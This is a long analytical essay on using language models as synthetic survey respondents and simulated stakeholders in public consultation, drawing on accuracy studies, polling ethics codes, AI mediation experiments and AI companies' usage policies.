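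Models do best on questions that pollsters ask all the time. The system that Morris and colleagues tested came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 on which party people would support for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by up to 12.8 points. This limits the value of buying synthetic answers, because the questions a model answers well are mostly ones that somebody has just asked real people. A model would probably do worse on a question about a city's rule on heating notices, which is new, local and obscure.

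Elections give a stricter test because estimates can be checked against the votes. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic data with averages of real polls on the same day in 14 US Senate races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, a measure that penalises large misses, was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 points for the polling averages. The synthetic data's error was larger but not disastrous, and the polls were not especially accurate either.

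The case for the method is stronger in consumer research. Suchecki and Florès describe a system, developed with Colgate-Palmolive, in which a model writes a free-text reaction to a product and software converts it into a rating. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the system ranked the products by people's intention to buy with about 90 per cent of the consistency that people show when asked twice. A company deciding which products to test on real customers needs little more than such a ranking. Tigre and Souto add that the system did not consistently reproduce patterns by gender, region or ethnicity.

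### Groups become caricatures

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two of Meta's Llama models on ten questions from the US General Social Survey and 16 from the World Values Survey in 63 countries. The models received basic demographic facts and, for the US questions, political views. When asked for probabilities, they closely reproduced the overall spread of US answers.

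The models, however, exaggerated the differences between groups. The share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in banks ranges from 13 to 24 per cent across seven political categories from liberal to conservative. Political views explain about 1.5 per cent of the variation in Americans' answers, but explained up to about 67 per cent in the models' answers. On whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, real respondents with different levels of education differed by under 5 points, while Sonnet 4.6's simulated respondents differed by 74. Someone using that model to find the group with the most extreme view would have picked the wrong group in half of the US comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones.

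This fits with flattening. A model can give nearly all its simulated conservatives the same answer and place that answer much too far from the one it gives liberals, which makes each group look too uniform and the groups look too far apart. Asking for a single answer probably causes some of the exaggeration. If 55 per cent of a group would say yes and the model picks the most likely answer for each persona, every persona will say yes. But asking for probabilities did not solve the problem, and Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5. Smith reports that Pew also found exaggerated differences between groups.

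Errors that make a group look more uniform than it is are worse for affected people than random errors. If a synthetic survey showed that disabled tenants were almost unanimous, city officials would have no reason to look for a tenant who would accept three days' notice in return for faster repairs. If she came to a meeting, they might dismiss her view as odd.

### Individuals disappear

Suchecki and Florès built 14,000 personas from real participants in the European Social Survey, 500 in each of 28 countries. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answer 15 questions as these personas and compared the results with the participants' own answers. The correlations were only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT. The models' answers correlated more strongly with the estimated average answer of people with the same profile (0.59 and 0.55) than the participants' own answers did (0.44).

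Suchecki and Florès conclude that a model works like a judge who infers an opinion from a few clues, rather than like a person drawn from a crowd, as researchers had assumed. The 31 attributes accounted for 19 per cent of the variation in human answers and produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers. Asking GPT-5-mini the same question about the same persona three times did not restore the missing individual variation, because its answers varied far less between runs than answers vary among people with similar profiles. When Suchecki and Florès removed the three most influential attributes, the model relied more on a few of those that remained. Longer personas may therefore make the answers more predictable without bringing them closer to the person's own. The prompt may have contributed to these results, since it told the models to role-play "a consumer" although the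 questions were mostly social and political, and it always listed personal values last.

A simple table can predict individuals' survey answers about as well as a language model. Chen and colleagues looked up the most common answer among real people with the same traits, and for the US questions this was right 58.9 per cent of the time. The best language model only equalled it, and logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2 per cent. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8 per cent of the time, while the models were right 17 to 25 per cent of the time when asked for one answer. Synthetic surveys may still be cheaper, because the table needs real answers to the same question and they are supposed to make those unnecessary. But the models add little when real answers exist, and nobody can check the models' predictions without them.

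Testing one question at a time also misses how people's opinions combine. A woman may be devout, relaxed about divorce and hostile to immigration, and a synthetic sample may match the totals on all three questions yet contain nobody like her. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) tested for this problem using 100 questions from each of two US surveys and six models, including small ones from OpenAI and Google. For each real person, they found the synthetic person with the most similar full set of answers. They took the distance within which 95 per cent of these matches fell and divided it by the equivalent distance between real people and their nearest human neighbours. A score of 1 means that the synthetic sample covers people as well as another human sample would.

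| How the respondents were made | World Values Survey (US) | ANES 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Another sample of real people | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Statistical model linking pairs of answers | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Each answer drawn at random from real answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

Every language model scored worse than a statistical method that draws each answer at random from the human answers to that question, ignoring how the same person answered the others. The comparison was uneven, because this method and a second one, which links pairs of answers, both used the human answers and the language models didn't. When Kumagae and Kaneko adjusted the models' totals to match the human ones, the models beat the first method but still trailed the second. Larger models, including GPT-5.4, mostly scored somewhat better but still scored below the second method. The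 score depends heavily on the 5% of people whom the synthetic sample matches worst. A pollster may be able to do without them, but a city consults the public partly to hear from people whose views it wouldn't have guessed.

All these tests used models less capable than today's. Newer models may predict more accurately what people in a given position tend to think. It is less clear whether they will stop giving the typical answer, since a model that is better at predicting typical opinion might give it even more reliably.

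### Correcting a large synthetic sample with a small human one

Researchers can repair some of these errors by interviewing a few real people and checking what the model would have predicted for them. The basic formula is:

corrected estimate = synthetic average + average of (human answer − model's prediction for that same human)

Suppose the city is considering a compromise of seven days' notice. A model produces answers for 10,000 synthetic tenants, and 62 per cent support it. The planner then interviews 200 tenants chosen at random, of whom 48 per cent support it. She gives the model the traits of those same 200 people, and it predicts 60 per cent support. The model was 12 points too high for the people she could check, so she assumes it was equally wrong about everyone:

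62 + (48 − 60) = 50 per cent

The model estimates that 60 per cent of the 200 tenants she happened to interview are favourable, compared with 62 per cent of all tenants, so the formula adds two points to the interview result.

To see how much she gains, count each yes as 1 and each no as 0, and suppose that the prediction errors (the differences in the formula's brackets) have a variance of 0.20. The uncertainty in the corrected figure is then:

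0.24 / 10,000 + 0.20 / 200 = about 0.001024

The 0.24 is the variance of the synthetic answers. The variance of a nearly even split is 0.25, so 200 interviews alone would give an estimate with a variance of 0.25 / 200 = 0.00125. To reach 0.001024 without the model, she would need 0.25 / 0.001024, or about 244 interviews. Adding the 10,000 synthetic answers therefore reduced her margin of error from 6.9 points to 6.3, as much as 44 more interviews would have. A million synthetic answers would not help much more, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 interviews.

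The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals, which is what it does worst. If the error variance were 0.05, the same 200 interviews would give the precision of more than 900. If the model predicts only yes or no, a variance of 0.20 means that it was wrong for 21 per cent of the people interviewed. The gain disappears at roughly 26 per cent, and above that the formula is less precise than the interviews alone. Chen and colleagues' models were wrong at least 41 per cent of the time on US questions, although some of those questions were harder because they had three or four options. More refined versions of the formula give poor predictions less weight, which prevents a loss of precision but can't produce a gain when the model predicts too poorly.

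The formula can also improve the overall figure while making one group's figure worse. If a model is 24 points too high for younger tenants and correct for older ones, and the groups are equal in size, subtracting 12 points from everyone corrects the average but makes the figure for older tenants 12 points too low. Tigre and Souto cite a study in which one correction for the whole population increased the bias for women by 58.5 per cent and reduced it for non-Hispanic white people by 44.7 per cent. To avoid this, the planner would have to interview enough people in each group she reports on, which would leave her less reason to use the model.

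### Trust, correct or walk away

The planner's calculation assumed that her 200 interviews were a random sample, but some of the people she invites will not reply. Tigre and Souto propose a procedure for this situation. They first distinguish between two errors in a synthetic panel, which can contain the wrong mix of people or give wrong answers for the people it contains. If the planner's profiles include too many students, she can give each student less weight. But if the model misjudges what students think, reweighting will not help, and she needs real students' answers.

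She then has three options. She may *trust* the synthetic result if it is confirmed by real people's answers to the question that she didn't use to set up the panel. She may *correct* it if she also has a list of everyone she invited, a record of who replied, and their answers. The correction resembles the formula above, except that it gives each person's error more weight if people like them seldom reply. Otherwise she should *abandon* the synthetic result.

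Correction also depends on two assumptions about the people who don't reply. Every kind of tenant must have some chance of replying, and among tenants with the same recorded traits, replying must not depend on the answer they would give. The second assumption could easily fail in a dispute over heating, because tenants who spent January in the cold may be keener to respond than neighbours of the same age and income. When Tigre and Souto simulated this kind of problem, their 95 per cent intervals, which should contain the true figure 95 times in 100, did so at most twice in 1,000. When the assumptions held, the corrected estimates had little bias, although in some conditions the intervals contained the true figure only 88 to 94 per cent of the time.

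A synthetic survey with no real people fails this procedure, because even deciding to trust the synthetic answers requires human evidence on the question. Tigre and Souto treat that evidence as specific to a model version, prompt, population and time, so the city can learn almost nothing about heating notices from a vendor's accuracy on last year's elections.

### What the savings are good for

AI stand-ins cost far less than human respondents. Lam and colleagues' fast sample cost about half a cent per synthetic respondent, so imitating each of the 2,012 Singaporeans once would cost about $10. Machine-learning researcher Ambuj Tewari writes in an article republished by AM 870 The Answer that a ten-minute survey of 1,000 real people costs tens of thousands of dollars.

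But the two products are not equally informative. If each interview cost the planner $20, her 10,000 synthetic answers saved her 44 interviews, or $880, and she still had to pay for the other 200. A city that can't afford a full survey also has cheaper options than a synthetic one. Interviewing 100 randomly chosen tenants would give a wide margin of error, about ten points, but the planner would know its size and could ask the tenants to explain their answers.

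Synthetic respondents are more clearly worth paying for when they are used to test a questionnaire. Before contacting anyone, the planner could test hers on 50 personas and discover that it asks tenants with electric heaters when their boiler was last serviced, or that it has no option for people who have already moved out. She would then fix the questionnaire and discard the personas' answers. If a problem turned out not to be real, she would have lost only a few minutes.

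This kind of pilot can miss problems with the questionnaire, because a model may understand a badly worded question that would confuse a tenant. The model may also not react to question order as people do. Kutzner and colleagues cite research in which people rated their life in general and one part of it, and the two ratings correlated 0.32 in one order and 0.67 in the other. Personas that answer the same way in either order would not reveal this effect, so the planner should still try the questionnaire on a few real tenants.

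Kutzner and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that simulates populations, distinguish exploratory uses such as this from replacing a human sample with synthetic people or using them to forecast what a population will do. They complain that people often cite success in exploration as evidence that synthetic people can forecast. Suchecki and Florès would also allow synthetic respondents for comparing broad segments of a population. Chen and colleagues' results make such comparisons look risky, since their models often chose the wrong segment.

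Publishing a finding about what tenants think requires much stronger evidence, because readers will assume that someone has already checked it with tenants and will not check it themselves. Even an accurate figure would not mean that the city had consulted anyone.

### A poll with no respondents

In March, the US nonprofit Heartland Forward reported in its *Maternal Health Poll* (2026) release that 88 per cent of Americans viewed deaths of women from pregnancy and childbirth as a serious problem. Only the final section explains that the company Aaru produced the figures by simulating thousands of individuals from demographic and behavioural data. The release adds that this approach is not subject to bias or to respondents getting tired.

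The 88 per cent could well be about right, since few people would call such deaths trivial. According to the release, nearly 60 per cent of "respondents", and 67.7 per cent of rural ones, also reported that they or someone close to them had complications in pregnancy or childbirth. This figure is more troubling, because simulated respondents have never been pregnant and have no friends or relatives who have. A reader could mistake it for evidence of where women are being harmed, and a health department might use it to decide where to send midwives.

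Heartland Forward's press release described the method as "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults". Readers who already know what to look for can tell from this that the poll was simulated, but the wording also states that the company surveyed adults. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported some of the findings, and its editors later updated the story to say that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. Twelve days after that story was first published, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality* (2026) repeated the nonprofit's statement that 88 per cent of Americans recognise the issue as serious.

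The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne responded by excluding all results from synthetic respondents, including those that mix them with real ones. It had found another AI-generated "poll" the same week, from the Public Sentiment Institute. The site holds that a poll has to ask people, and it also gives a statistical reason. Averaging polls helps because different pollsters make partly different mistakes, but synthetic surveys may share mistakes because they draw on similar text and sometimes on earlier polls. If new models then learn from published synthetic results, the averages could drift away from what people think.

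In June 2026, AAPOR's members amended their professional code to cover these cases. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (AAPOR, 2026) reserves the words "participant" and "respondent" for human beings, and says that researchers should not use "poll" or "survey" to describe data created through AI. Researchers who use such data have to identify it, explain how they generated it, state how many human responses they collected, and report whether and how anyone checked the AI's output. Under these rules, Heartland Forward's release would have needed a different title. It would also have had to state how many people, if any, answered the questions, and acknowledge the limitations of the simulation, which it presents as more accurate than traditional polling. The code also forbids fabrication by any method. That rule covers Wedgewood Polls, which admitted to using invented data in its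 surveys, according to *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026).

Esomar, an international market research association, issued guidance in 2025 to help buyers evaluate synthetic data products, as Suchecki and Florès mention. Buyers need this help because much market research is never published, so outsiders can't catch its mistakes. AAPOR's disclosure rules apply both to public results and to results given privately to a client. But AAPOR is a professional association and can't make a newspaper or nonprofit follow its code.

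The code allows researchers to combine people's answers with model-generated ones if they disclose it. If the planner published her corrected estimate of 50 per cent, she would have to say that she interviewed 200 tenants, that a model generated the other 10,000 answers, and how she combined them. A headline saying that the city had surveyed 10,200 tenants would break the code, even if the estimate were exactly right.

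## Simulated stakeholders in public deliberation

Even a perfect survey records what tenants think before they have debated the heating rule, and a public meeting might change their minds. Several AI systems are now said to support or imitate such meetings, and they differ in how much say they leave to the people affected.

A mediator uses what real participants wrote to draft a statement they might all accept. A digital representative uses one person's answers to act for that person. A simulated stakeholder is based only on a description, such as "tenant, 67, uses a wheelchair", and not on a real person.

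| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Who can correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Opinions and criticisms that participants wrote | A draft statement for the group | The participants, before it is final |
| Digital representative | One person's interview, opinions or past answers | Opinions, criticisms or votes on that person's behalf | That person, if the system shows them the output and they look |
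| Simulated stakeholder | A description of a kind of person | Speeches and votes that belong to nobody | Nobody it describes, unless the organiser asks them |

### Drafting common ground

The best-known mediator is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. If the city used it for the heating dispute, a small group of tenants and landlords would each write a short paragraph about what they want and why. One language model would turn these into many candidate statements, perhaps 32. A second model would predict how each person would rank the candidates, based on that person's paragraph. The system would then combine the predicted rankings with a standard voting method and show the group the winner or the top few. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) calls this a simulated election.

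Real people take over after that. In the experiments, they ranked the statements, wrote criticisms of the winner, ranked a revised set, and chose between the old winner and the new one. Each question took about 15 minutes. If the first draft called only for "reasonable notice", the wheelchair user could object that it left out people with nowhere accessible to go, and the system would have her objection when it wrote the next draft.

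In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators. The preference was modest, at a little over 56 per cent according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups also ended up less divided. The first drafts weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, while the revised drafts gave minorities somewhat more weight. A designer could increase or remove this extra weight by changing the voting method, so whoever runs the machine has some power over the result.

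The participants never read one another's paragraphs and learn the other side's views only through the machine's summary, which limits the deliberation. The machine also doesn't inform anyone about the issue, as *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out, so somebody has to explain the heating rule first. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the critic Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A joint statement can also win agreement by being vague. When *Habermolt* compared ten ways of producing one, none was best at both winning the participants' recognition and giving officials something definite to act on.

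### Acting for one person

A digital representative responds to the draft in a participant's place. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, trained models to do this for the criticism step in sessions like those above. Each model received the question, one participant's opinion, the draft statement and sometimes other facts about the participant, and had to write the criticism that participant would write. The models were trained on 1,828 people and tested on 462 others.

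They argue that a good representative needn't reproduce a person's words, as long as the process ends with a result the person likes equally well. In simplified form:

loss = agreement with the statement based on real criticisms − agreement with the statement based on the model's criticisms

The specially trained models showed little or no loss, while ordinary ones did clearly worse. But another model estimated the agreement, and nobody asked the participants whether they accepted their substitutes. The measure can also miss a minority objection. When the researchers replaced only one person's criticism, good and bad substitutes led to final statements that a model rated about equally close to the original, probably because the mediator tends to ignore outlying criticisms. A representative that omitted a point only the wheelchair user had raised might therefore show no loss. Jarrett and colleagues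 present their models as simulation tools and don't propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

*Habermolt* put representatives into public use. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes. At set intervals it joins debates, where it writes an opinion, ranks the proposed joint statements and may add one of its own. A weekly email directs users to the contribution that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion, only eight had ever revised one.

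Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the opinions give reason for doubt. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same four words, although nearly all of these agents had substantial notes about their users. Longer notes didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Interviewing the user about the topic seemed to help. The opinions written after interviews, of which there were only 33, had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.75 for those agents wrote on their own (identical texts score 1). Correcting an agent changes only what it does next, so users have to find and fix its earlier contributions by hand, and a busy person has more to check with each debate the agent joins.

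### 640 simulated Koreans

Simulated stakeholders take the least work of the three designs because they need no interviews and nobody to check them. Jang and colleagues tested whether they can show how a real public would deliberate. To do so, they would have to start with roughly the public's opinions and change them because of what others say.

The researchers used 640 Korean personas, four for each combination of sex, age band, education and region, each with a written life story. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys, four about the environment and four about the low birth rate. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol was the main model. The researchers repeated the main tests with five others, including GPT-6-luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1.

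GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the survey results by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. Nearly all its personas preferred flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave payments, for example, while only 61 per cent of the people surveyed did. In 110 comparisons where one group of real people favoured a position more than another group did, the personas differed in the same direction 49 times and in the opposite direction 51 times, about what chance would produce. The personas also varied far too little within groups. When asked to pick a first and second choice from a longer list, two personas of the same sex, age band, education and region made identical choices 46 to 47 per cent of the time, compared with 4 to 8 per cent for two real people.

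Giving the model a full life story did not narrow the gap more than giving it four demographic facts. The average gap per question was 41 points with no persona, 30 with the four facts and 31 with the life story. The other five models had gaps of 23 to 31 points.

### Debating with nobody

Poor starting opinions wouldn't necessarily ruin a simulated debate, because an organiser could choose a mix of agents that matches the public. Jang and colleagues therefore put six agents in each room, three on either side, and ran three rounds of debate. In each round, every agent read the whole discussion so far and spoke once. Afterwards, it privately chose a side again.

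The transcripts look like those of a good meeting. Between 35 and 50 per cent of the agents changed sides. The agents responded to one another's points more often as the debate went on, and the average number of distinct reasons per agent rose from 2.3 to 4.1.

To test whether the agents were influencing one another, the researchers ran what they call a sealed monologue. The same six agents, with the same starting positions and the same question, again spoke for three rounds, but each saw only its own earlier speeches. After each round, the agents answered the same private question. The researchers then compared how many agents ended on each side with the result of the debate.

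The debates and monologues produced nearly the same results. When the question was which climate technology the government should favour, each room started with three agents for renewable energy and three for recycling. An average of 1.50 agents per room supported renewable energy after the debates, compared with 1.45 after the monologues. Averaged over all the questions, the difference between debate and monologue was less than half an agent per room in five of the six models.

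The agents seem to have drifted towards the model's preferred answer as they produced arguments of their own. On six of seven questions, rooms ended in similar places whether all six agents started on one side, all six on the other, or three on each. Random changes of answer don't explain the drift. When the researchers asked the private question again with no speeches, 16 per cent of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split.

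The drift was also easy to stop. About half of GPT-6-sol's agents changed sides when the prompt did not mention their starting position, but almost none did when the first prompt included a line telling them which side they supported. The other models' agents also moved much less with that line included. An organiser could therefore change how open-minded simulated tenants appear by adding or removing one sentence.

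Hearing others did have some effect. Room by room, debates and monologues differed slightly more than two runs of the same monologue did, mostly on the one question that divided the personas fairly evenly. We don't know how a human debate would do on the same test, because people also change their minds while thinking alone and nobody ran sealed monologues with humans. But a lively transcript is poor evidence of persuasion, since rooms in which no agent changed sides scored at least as well as the others on almost every measure of discussion quality. Those measures are rough, and two human annotators often disagreed about how well a speech justified its claims.

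### A real panel on two reactors

In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume or halt construction of the nuclear reactors Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The panel answered surveys at the start, after studying the issue, and after a three-day discussion. Jang and colleagues compared the panel with 498 agents per model, built from the records of people who took the first survey. Each agent's profile gave a real respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The researchers chose records so that the respondents' initial opinions matched the panel's, but did not tell the agents those opinions. The agents read short summaries of both sides and debated in 83 groups of six.

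This table gives the percentage in favour of resuming construction, among those who took a side.

| | At the start | After information | After discussion | After sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | – |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
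| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

With each of the six models, the simulation ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. Each model gave the panel's actual recommendation when the researchers asked for it directly, so the simulations didn't differ for lack of that information. Giving the plant a fictional name didn't bring the simulations noticeably closer to the real panel.

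The agents also gave little weight to their peers. The researchers showed them an argument against their current position and varied only its label. GPT-6-sol's agents switched sides 93 per cent of the time when the argument was labelled as their own previous speech, 75 per cent when it had no label, and 18 per cent when it was labelled as another participant's. In every model, agents switched less often when the argument was labelled as another participant's than when it had no label.

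This test was harder for the models than it could have been. The real session included experts, questions and moderators, the researchers wrote the summaries themselves, and five facts give little information about a person. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning. The models still usually identified which of two groups, such as supporters of different parties, was keener on resuming construction.

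Among panel members who had an opinion, the share who supported resuming barely changed during the three-day session, so agents that never changed their minds would have reproduced that part of the result. But the undecided fell from 35.8 to 3.3 per cent of the panel, and support for resuming rose from about 37 to 57 per cent of the whole panel. An organiser previewing such a meeting would most want to know which way the undecided third would go, and every model would have predicted the wrong majority.

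### Arguments without a public

Jang and colleagues still think simulated debate might be useful for surfacing arguments for people to inspect, without claiming that any public holds them. Their agents gave varied reasons, usually for both sides. The researchers could not test whether real people have the same reasons, because the surveys recorded opinions and not arguments. Judging by the AI-written comments on US rules, a simulated debate would probably raise many real objections and a larger number that nobody had made.

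An organiser who uses simulated debate this way has to report the arguments it produced, not how many agents accepted a proposal. That four of six simulated tenants accepted seven days is not evidence about real tenants. But if an agent argues that seven days may be too short when the landlord has to order a part, a heating engineer can check that claim, whatever its source. The mock debate may not be necessary. Agents in sealed monologues justified their claims at least as well as agents in debates, so the planner could probably get an equally useful list by asking one model for the arguments on both sides.

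### Changing who attends

*AGORA* (Cho and Wu, 2026) uses simulated stakeholders for sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input to see how much the result depends on it. Older, richer and car-owning residents tend to dominate meetings about public transport. An agency can't repeat a meeting with different attendees to find out whether this affected the plan, but AGORA can rerun a simulated one. It varies who attends and keeps the network, the passengers' journeys and the scoring of plans the same.

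Each simulated meeting draws eight attendees from 64 personas. There are eight attendance profiles, including a representative mix, one dominated by affluent older people, and one dominated by people who depend on public transport. In each of up to eight rounds, a planning agent proposes routes, software calculates costs and coverage, the attendees criticise the plan and vote, and the agent revises it. A plan passes if the average vote is at least 0.55 out of 1, no more than 20 per cent of journeys go unserved, and no group's service differs too much from the average.

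Cho and Wu ran each profile ten times on two small test networks and found no statistically significant effect of attendance on the plans. Representative meetings tended to produce slightly smaller disparities between groups. The pass rules made results more uniform across profiles on the smaller network, but rejected at least half the plans from every profile on the larger one.

Cho and Wu conclude that a well-designed process can make plans depend less on who attends. The Korean results suggest a less encouraging explanation, that simulated debates may often reach the same outcome whoever takes part. If so, the plans will seem not to depend on attendance even where plans from real debates would.

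Their control has a related weakness. When they switched off criticism and revision, every profile produced the same plan, so they infer that attendance affects the outcome through deliberation. But the control could only choose a finished plan from a short list, which left little room for its results to vary. Some of the variation among the simulated meetings may be due to chance.

Cho and Wu say that AGORA does not reproduce how people behave at meetings and is not meant to replace them. But they also recommend "representative synthetic populations" as a safeguard when an agency can't guarantee balanced attendance. This is sensible if the agency uses them to check how a plan would affect people who didn't come. If it instead counts them as participants, it would be using invented wheelchair users, for example, in place of real ones it could try to reach.

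### Rehearsing a meeting or replacing it

Slow consultation can hurt people too. Tessler, Evans and colleagues describe a dispute over how the United States allocates donated kidneys. The old system seemed to treat elderly patients unfairly and give too little weight to medical urgency. Public consultation led to a ten-factor formula that doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years. A model could probably have listed the main objections in an afternoon, and an earlier start might have helped people on the waiting list. But the model could not have determined which trade-offs patients would accept.

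The best-documented rehearsal is of an evacuation, not a public meeting. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes about 16 months of work with a university's emergency team to simulate crowds leaving a graduation ceremony, eventually with 13,000 agents. The staff began to trust the simulation when it reproduced the usual 20-minute exit time. They then used it to plan volunteer training and evacuation procedures, and rejected a proposed exit behind the stage after it performed worse than another. Nobody has tested whether these changes would make a real emergency safer.

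In an early version, every agent moved at the same speed. A staff member noticed and asked about disabled people, who might need the exit with a ramp. The rehearsal was useful partly because somebody who knew the real crowd could see what was missing. Li and colleagues think such simulations work best for recurring events that users can check against experience, and for decisions that users can make themselves.

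A housing office preparing for its heating meeting is in a similar position. It has the minutes of earlier meetings and controls the room, the agenda and the leaflet. Simulated tenants might ask whether the three days include weekends, and staff could then rewrite the leaflet. The simulated tenants don't need to hold typical opinions for this to work, and real tenants can still raise whatever the rehearsal missed.

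Simulated stakeholders can also contribute during a real meeting. *The Empty Chair* describes a tool that transcribed the discussion at a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability and added comments in the roles of absent people. Participants and facilitators said that it started new discussions and raised valuable perspectives. The trial was small, and its success was judged by those in the room, although only the absent people could have said whether the tool represented them accurately. A facilitator could treat each comment as a reason to contact one of the absent people before the next session.

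Nobody seems to have documented a public body cancelling a meeting because it had already simulated one, but such a case would be easy to miss, because a meeting that officials never schedule leaves no minutes. Officials still have reason to be tempted. Electric Twin sells simulated audiences, and *Permission to go*, Government Transformation's profile of its founder, presents the technology as a way to transform British policymaking. It gives the company's figures of 96 per cent accuracy and answers 100,000 times faster than a survey.

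*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) explains how a simulation could replace a meeting without anyone deciding to abolish the meeting. A dispute about how landlords and tenants should share a burden becomes a technical question about what the model predicts. Officials who can't examine the model defer to whoever built or commissioned it. Once the model's output is in the official record, later studies may use it as an established baseline.

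Luo and colleagues would allow a simulation to inform policy only if the people it simulates help to design it, check its results against their own experience and have a formal way to contest them. They also want someone other than the commissioning body to validate it. To meet these conditions for the heating rule, the city would have to find disabled tenants, explain the proposal and listen to their objections, which is most of a consultation. The simulation would therefore save much less than its price suggests.

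The city could guard against a rehearsal replacing the real meeting by announcing the meeting's date before the rehearsal, then recording what it changed as a result. If a three-day assembly costs too much, the city could explain the proposal to 30 tenants and landlords and have them spend an hour writing, reading a draft and criticising it with a mediator's help. That would still be cheap, and the objections would come from people who have to live with the rule.

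## Rules for when a model should help, qualify or decline

A city that wants to hear from 30 tenants can usually find them. A chat assistant can make officials more or less likely to look, depending partly on how it answers the planner who wants a list of objections and the consultant who wants 5,000 letters. AI companies' existing rules cover some of these requests. Most of the rules forbid deception, so they deal fairly well with the consultant's request, but they give little guidance for cases where officials openly use a simulation instead of asking anyone.

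### What companies forbid and what they tell their models

Companies write separate rules for customers and for models. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product, and a customer who breaks it can lose their account even if the model did what they asked. A model specification describes how a developer's model should behave, and the developer uses it to guide training and testing.

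Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers the consultant's plan almost exactly. Customers may not create fake personas to mislead people about "how widely a view is held", with astroturfing given as an example. They may not hide who sponsors a message meant to influence officials, or send officials automated messages at scale "that conceal their artificial origin". They also may not build or sell tools for such campaigns, so the ban applies to the software company as well as its client. ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

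Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June 2024, barred customers from using its models to lobby officials, legislators or regulatory agencies at all. Read literally, the ban covered a tenant asking the city to keep its fourteen days' notice, while her landlord could still pay a lawyer to write to the same office. After users told the company that the ban limited policy research, civic education and political writing, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced narrower rules from 15 September 2025, aimed at deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters.

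OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec, ranks its instructions by authority, and no user or business customer can override those at the top, or "root", level. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) includes a root rule against content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. Under this rule, the model may write a candidate's speech addressed to everyone, but not a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. *SpecEval (2025)* found that one OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, followed this rule less well than it followed the specification on average. The rule concerns the people a message targets, whereas the consultant's letters are a problem because of who appears to have sent them.

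OpenAI has mostly left that problem to its usage policies. The 2025 specification notes that those policies prohibit campaigning and lobbying, including political messaging at scale. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would stop testing new models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate, and would rely on its terms of service and monitoring instead. OpenAI says it leaves misuse such as spam and scams to these other controls because the harm depends on what people do with a text after the model has written it, which the model can't see.

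OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Spec on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Two of them bear directly on affected people. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found the "red lines", the company's broadest commitments, unchanged from the old version. In one of them, OpenAI commits not to let people use its models for "eroding participation in civic processes".

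Mowshowitz also quotes a new passage about users who might regret a request, such as someone about to send an angry email. The model may help such users reflect, but may not treat its prediction of what they would decide "as a decision the user has already made". OpenAI wrote this rule about users, but it seems at least as good a rule for people outside the conversation, whom the model knows less well and who can't correct it.

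Anthropic instructs Claude through a document it calls a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's preference for principles and rules of action. A model with good character would presumably refuse to forge 5,000 letters, but it would still need a way to recognise less obvious cases.

### When nobody is deceived

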